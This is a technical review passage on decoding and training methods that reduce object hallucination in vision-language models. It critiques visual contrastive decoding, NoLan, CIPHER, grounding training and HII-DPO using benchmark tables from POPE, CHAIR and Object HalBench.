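Without VCD, "snowboard" has a probability of 54%, "skis" 44% and "teapot" 2%. Adding noise to the image lowers the logit for "skis" a lot but barely lowers the one for "snowboard", which suggests that "snowboard" came from habit. After VCD's correction, "skis" becomes more likely than "snowboard".

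"Teapot" now scores higher than both, because the noise made an unlikely word even less likely. VCD prevents this with a plausibility rule, which discards any word whose original probability is below a set fraction of the top word's, usually a tenth. Here the cut-off is 5.4%, which rules out "teapot" and leaves "skis" as the most likely word, at 69%.

### Why VCD raised POPE scores

Yin and colleagues argue that VCD's gains on POPE have little to do with hallucination. They first tested LLaVA-1.5-7B with greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable word. The table gives accuracy on POPE's COCO questions, with the share of "yes" answers in parentheses. The control in the last row answers "yes" whenever the probabilities of "yes" and "no" are close.

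| Method | Random | Popular | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 87.1% (39.2%) | 85.8% (40.4%) | 83.6% (42.6%) |
| Greedy with VCD | 88.6% (46.4%) | 86.2% (48.8%) | 81.9% (53.1%) |
| Greedy, close calls become "yes" | 89.6% (44.2%) | 87.3% (46.5%) | 83.6% (50.1%) |

Half of the right answers are "yes", so a model that says "yes" only 40% of the time can become more accurate by saying it more often. The control, which needs no second prediction, matched or beat VCD on all three versions. On adversarial questions about GQA, another set of photographs, LLaVA already said "yes" 54.0% of the time. VCD raised this to 63.3%, and accuracy fell from 80.9% to 78.0%.

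The push towards "yes" comes from the noise. When LLaVA was given only the noisy copies of the random version's images, it answered "yes" 28.2% of the time. This is sensible when little is visible, but it means that the second prediction contains few of the habitual "yes" answers that VCD should remove. Subtracting that prediction instead reduces the model's tendency to answer "no", which makes "yes" more likely.

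The other reason is that many studies of these methods use sampling, in which the model draws each word at random according to its probability. In one of Yin and colleagues' examples, LLaVA gives "no" a probability of 91.2% when asked about an absent phone, so sampling produces a wrong "yes" 8.8% of the time. The plausibility rule removes "yes" because 8.8% is less than a tenth of 91.2%. The model then always answers correctly, even without any contrast between images.

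On GQA's popular questions, sampling scored 77.3%, the plausibility rule alone 78.6%, and full VCD 78.7%. Results on the adversarial questions were similar. On the random questions, full VCD scored 1.2 points higher than the rule alone, so the rule doesn't explain all of VCD's improvement.

VCD also worsened results outside POPE. With greedy decoding, it raised the share of LLaVA's captions that included a wrong object from 21.6% to 25.4%. LLaVA's score on the perception part of MME, a broad test of VLMs, fell from 1,475 to 1,390.

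#### Newer models and longer captions

The critique still holds for newer models. *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (Bendre, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) measured the share of three models' captions that included a wrong object.

| Method | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 57.4% | 31.2% | 33.5% |
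| Sampling with VCD | 57.2% | 28.8% | 33.5% |
| Sampling with the plausibility rule alone | 53.4% | 23.5% | 29.7% |
| Greedy decoding | 50.0% | 22.8% | 29.4% |

VCD includes the plausibility rule, so the second and third rows differ only in the contrast between the two predictions. Adding the contrast made all three models worse. These figures don't include recall, so greedy captions may also name fewer real objects, but that wouldn't be evidence that VCD helps.

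LLaVA wrongly said "yes" about 257 absent objects in POPE, and Bendre and colleagues found that VCD pushed 96.5% of those answers further towards "yes". It pushed correct "yes" answers by almost the same amount. Adding the best single constant to every answer raised accuracy from 85.5% with greedy decoding to 86.9%, which was higher than with any of the three contrastive methods they tested.

Their conclusion that none of the three methods responds usefully to hallucination is too strong for SID, which makes its second prediction from the least informative image tokens. SID shifted correct answers towards "yes" about twice as much as wrong ones, and the size of the shift separated correct from wrong answers with an AUROC of 69.1%. If a constant cancelled the overall shift, the remaining difference might be of some use.

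*Decoupling Contrastive Decoding* (2025) also reports that noise sometimes fails to bring out hallucinations, and shows VCD changing correct answers from LLaVA-1.5-7B to wrong ones. Its method replaces the noise with a learned distortion that makes the model name likely but absent objects, such as a motorcycle. This could give the method better predictions to subtract, but a contrastive method still has to beat greedy decoding to show that the contrast helps.

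### NoLan: subtracting the text-only prediction

In *NoLan*, Ren, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured the language prior more directly by removing the image instead of adding noise to it. They first asked whether hallucinations come from the vision encoder or the language model.

Ren and colleagues tested LLaVA-1.5's encoder on the POPE questions that the model got wrong. They used the CLIP model that supplies the encoder to compare each image with the text "A photo of a [object]". CLIP's similarity scores gave the right answer 83.0% of the time, with a precision of 83.7% and a recall of 98.3%. They conclude that the encoder can detect the objects and that the errors arise later.

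The published figures don't support this for hallucinations. A new calculation from the precision and recall indicates that the object was present in about 82% of these questions, so most of the errors were missed objects. A program that always answered "yes" would have scored 82%, almost the same as CLIP. When the object was absent, the case that matters for hallucination, CLIP was right only about 15% of the time. The test suggests that LLaVA misses many objects that its encoder has detected, but it provides little evidence that the encoder is right when LLaVA reports objects that aren't there.

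Ren and colleagues then used the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical, to compare LLaVA's word probabilities with and without the image. The divergence averaged 1.20 for correct answers and 0.46 for wrong ones, so the image changed the prediction less when the model was wrong. They take this as evidence that the language prior dominates the wrong answers. But the image would also hardly change the prediction if the encoder passed on a weak signal. Most of the wrong answers are again missed objects.

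#### The decoding rule

NoLan has the same form as VCD:

score(word) = logit(word | image, text) + α × [logit(word | image, text) − logit(word | text)]

The simpler version, NoLan-Base, sets α to 1. NoLan-Plus makes the correction stronger when the two predictions are similar:

α = 0.8 × [tanh(1/γ) + 1]

Here γ is the average of the KL divergences in the two directions. The function tanh(1/γ) approaches 1 when γ is small and 0 when γ is large, so α lies between 0.8 and 1.6. In practice α may vary little, since at the average divergences that Ren and colleagues report, it would be 1.59 for wrong answers and 1.45 for correct ones.

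They tested LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, both in 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions, and Qwen-VL. The largest gain in accuracy on POPE was 8.4 points, for InstructBLIP. Because their baseline was sampling, the gains could have the same explanation as VCD's. The table also includes Yin and colleagues' scores for LLaVA-1.5-7B with greedy decoding on the COCO questions.

| Method | Random | Popular | Adversarial |
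|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 83.3% | 81.9% | 79.0% |
| Sampling with VCD | 87.7% | 85.4% | 80.9% |
| Sampling with NoLan-Plus | 87.1% | 85.8% | 83.8% |
| Greedy decoding | 87.1% | 85.8% | 83.6% |

NoLan-Plus and greedy decoding score almost the same and seem to make the same kinds of error. On the random version, one set of NoLan-Plus results has a precision of 97.3% and a recall of 76.1%, and Yin and colleagues' figures for greedy decoding imply 97.3% and 76.3%. NoLan's rule enlarges the gaps between the logits, so sampling more often picks the top answer, as greedy decoding always does. These figures come from two studies whose set-ups may differ slightly, but they give little evidence that subtracting the language prior improved LLaVA's answers on these questions.

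Results on other tests were mostly positive. LLaVA-1.5-7B's score on MM-Vet, a set of open-ended questions, rose from 31.1 to 33.3 with NoLan-Plus, and its hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench fell from 76% to 68%. InstructBLIP-7B got worse at counting. General ability seems largely intact, but none of these tests measures how many of the objects actually in an image are still mentioned in the caption.

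### CIPHER: removing directions from the hidden states

NoLan changes the model's final scores. *Fighting Hallucinations with Counterfactuals* (Dastmalchi, An and colleagues, CVPR 2026) presents CIPHER, a four-step method that changes the model's hidden states instead. Dastmalchi and colleagues say that earlier training-free methods mostly target errors caused by text, while CIPHER targets errors that arise from the visual input.

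1. Take 5,000 COCO photographs with true captions, and have GPT-3.5 add plausible but false objects to each caption.
2. Add noise to each photograph, then have Stable Diffusion remove the noise while following the false caption. The layout mostly survives, but new things appear, such as a bunch of grapes. Five versions of each photograph give 25,000 edited images.
3. Run the VLM on the original and the edited images, each time with the true caption. Average the hidden states over the caption's words and subtract the original's average from the edited version's. A technique called singular value decomposition then finds the few directions that account for most of these differences.
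4. While the model writes, remove those directions from its hidden states in layers 16 to 32.

The last step uses this formula, where h is a hidden state and v₁ to vᵣ are the directions:

h(new) = h − (h·v₁)v₁ − … − (h·vᵣ)vᵣ

For example, removing the direction (0, 1) from the two-dimensional state (3, 2) would leave (3, 0). The hidden states in LLaVA-1.5 have thousands of dimensions, and CIPHER removes eight directions from them. It removes 64 for MiniGPT-4 and 32 for mPLUG-Owl2.

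The table shows the share of captions that mention a wrong object, with captions limited to 64 tokens. Beam search is the fairest baseline because CIPHER also uses it. This search keeps several partial captions at each step and ends with the most probable one. Nullu, an earlier method, derives its directions from edited text instead of edited images. The last column gives recall for a selection of the objects in each image.

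| Model | Beam search | Nullu | CIPHER | Recall, greedy → CIPHER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 19.5% | 15.2% | 13.1% | 64.1% → 64.6% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 30.1% | 21.4% | 18.5% | 45.5% → 46.0% |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | 20.3% | 15.6% | 13.6% | 60.3% → 60.6% |

CIPHER cut errors by about a third or more in all three models, and recall didn't fall, which makes it more convincing than methods that reduce errors by naming fewer objects. But the recall figures come from a separate test that allowed 256 tokens, and the gain in that test was smaller. LLaVA's precision rose from 92.5% with beam search to 93.7% with CIPHER, or about a sixth fewer errors. Dastmalchi and colleagues also chose the number of directions by comparing CHAIR scores, which may make the results in the table look slightly better than they would on new images.

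GPT-4V, an earlier VLM from OpenAI, rated descriptions from all three models as more accurate and more detailed when the models used CIPHER, though it judged only 24 images. CIPHER ran as fast as greedy decoding, whereas VCD took twice as long. All three models are old, and the tests focus on descriptions and hallucination, so they give little evidence of how CIPHER affects other abilities.

#### What the directions represent

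Dastmalchi and colleagues trained linear probes to distinguish hidden states for original inputs from those for altered ones. The probes were right 86–89% of the time when the image had changed and 73–80% when the caption had changed. The team infers that hallucination directions are clearer with edited images than with edited captions.

Another possible reason is that every edited image passed through Stable Diffusion and none of the originals did, so the probes and the directions could partly reflect the look of generated images. Running the original photographs through the same process and pairing them with their true captions would provide a control.

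The edits also differ from the usual hallucination, in which a model's description includes an object that isn't in the picture. When an edit adds grapes to the picture, the caption is still true but leaves them out. Edits that replace an object come closer to the usual hallucination because they make part of the caption false.

CIPHER's results show that changing the later layers can reduce errors without reducing the number of objects mentioned in captions. They leave open whether the errors began in the vision encoder, because CIPHER's directions come from the language model's layers and states that mix the image with the caption.

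### Training models to locate objects

In *Does Object Grounding Really Reduce Hallucination of Large Vision-Language Models?*, Geigle, Timofte and Glavaš (2024) tested models built on three different language models and found that training the models to locate objects had little or no effect on hallucination in open-ended captions. Such training should help if models hallucinate because they connect words poorly with parts of the image, and earlier studies had reported an improvement. Geigle and colleagues argue that those studies relied on COCO images, which models often see in training, and on questions rather than captions.

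This fits evidence from linear probes that models often have visual information their answers don't reflect. A model could learn to locate a pair of skis when asked and still write captions as it did before. Later work suggests that information about where objects are helps more when it determines which sentences a model learns to write. HII-DPO uses an object detector for this purpose.

### HII-DPO: learning from pictures with an object missing

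OpenAI trained GPT-5 partly on tasks with a whole image missing. *HII-DPO* removes only one object from an image and trains the model not to mention it. The researchers started with 8,000 photographs from the Visual Genome collection. A detector found an object, such as a sink in a bathroom, and they masked it repeatedly until the detector no longer found it. The model then described the masked picture ten times, and the researchers kept the picture if at least five descriptions mentioned the missing object.

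The training data consist of pairs of sentences that the model wrote to continue the same description. In each pair, one sentence names only objects that the detector confirms, and the other names at least one object that the detector can't find. For a masked picture of a ski slope, the better sentence might mention the snow and the worse one a pair of skis.

The training method is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which minimises:

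loss = −log σ(k × [log(P(better) / P₀(better)) − log(P(worse) / P₀(worse))])

P is the probability that the model being trained assigns to a sentence, and P₀ is the probability that a frozen copy of the original model assigns to it. Both models receive the masked picture and the description so far. σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and k is 0.1. The loss falls when the better sentence becomes more probable relative to the worse one. Comparison with the frozen copy discourages the model from changing more than necessary. Obliviate, by contrast, retrains only the language modelling head.

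#### How much the missing objects contribute

The next table compares four versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B. SENTINEL is an earlier method that uses similar pairs of sentences but not HII-DPO's pictures. For the third version, the researchers masked objects at random and did not filter for pictures that trigger hallucinations. Object HalBench, like AMBER, is a standard test of descriptions. The last two columns show results on about 800 masked COCO images on which several models had hallucinated the missing object.

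| Training | Object HalBench, descriptions with an error | AMBER, descriptions with an error | Masked object named in description | "Yes" to masked object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.7% | 35.5% | 68.6% | 52.2% |
| SENTINEL | 5.5% | 14.6% | 38.8% | 38.3% |
| Random masking | 9.3% | 15.8% | 37.2% | 40.3% |
| HII-DPO | 4.0% | 13.5% | 18.8% | 28.1% |

On the two standard tests, random masking gave about 89% of HII-DPO's improvement, and SENTINEL did better than random masking. Most of the improvement on these tests seems to come from training on corrected sentences, regardless of which objects are missing. In support of this, HII-DPO's error rate on Object HalBench rose from 4.0% to 12.5% when the training pairs contained whole descriptions instead of sentences.

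Choosing pictures that trigger hallucinations mattered more on the masked images, where random masking gave only 63% of the improvement in descriptions and 49% of the improvement on yes/no questions. This is some evidence that links between a scene and its usual objects cause errors, since one would expect this result if HII-DPO weakened those links. But the training and test images went through the same masking process, so the model may partly have learned to be cautious about pictures with a masked area.

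The researchers also tested three Qwen models. Qwen2-VL-2B named the masked object in 59.0% of its descriptions but answered "yes" to only 4.1% of direct questions about it. HII-DPO training cut the rate in descriptions to 15.5% and left the rate of "yes" answers almost unchanged, at 4.7%. Qwen2-VL-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B showed a similar gap before training. The images were chosen because models name the missing object when describing them, which inflates the gap. Even so, these models could usually detect that the object wasn't visible, which means that many of their errors came from the way they write descriptions.

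#### Coverage and general ability

The reported AMBER results leave out Cover, the benchmark's version of recall. Much of the improvement in several other preference-trained versions of LLaVA came from naming fewer objects, so the fall from 52.7% to 4.0% on Object HalBench may overstate how much better this model became at telling real objects from absent ones. Comparing the models at equal recall, as Lee did, would show how much of the gain remains.

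HII-DPO mostly preserved general ability. LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy on VQAv2 fell from 78.5% to 77.8%, its score on TextVQA, a test of reading text in images, stayed at 58.2%, and its MM-Vet score rose from 31.0 to 33.8. Qwen2.5-VL-7B lost 2.2 points on MM-Vet. HII-DPO also reduced hallucination in LLaVA-1.5-13B's descriptions, but an earlier method, Re-Align, did better on direct questions about masked objects, with 39.4% "yes" answers compared with 43.8% for HII-DPO.

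In a more aggressive version, the researchers added their pictures to SENTINEL's training data and trained LLaVA-1.5-7B to give a correct description a higher probability with the original photograph than with the masked one. Errors on Object HalBench fell to 1.5%, and the model named the masked object in only 8.6% of its descriptions. But most of a description remains true when one object disappears, and this training penalises the true parts along with the false one. The researchers report that it often makes the model briefer and less likely to describe uncertain details, which is why coverage needs checking. Accuracy on VQAv2 fell to 77.0%.
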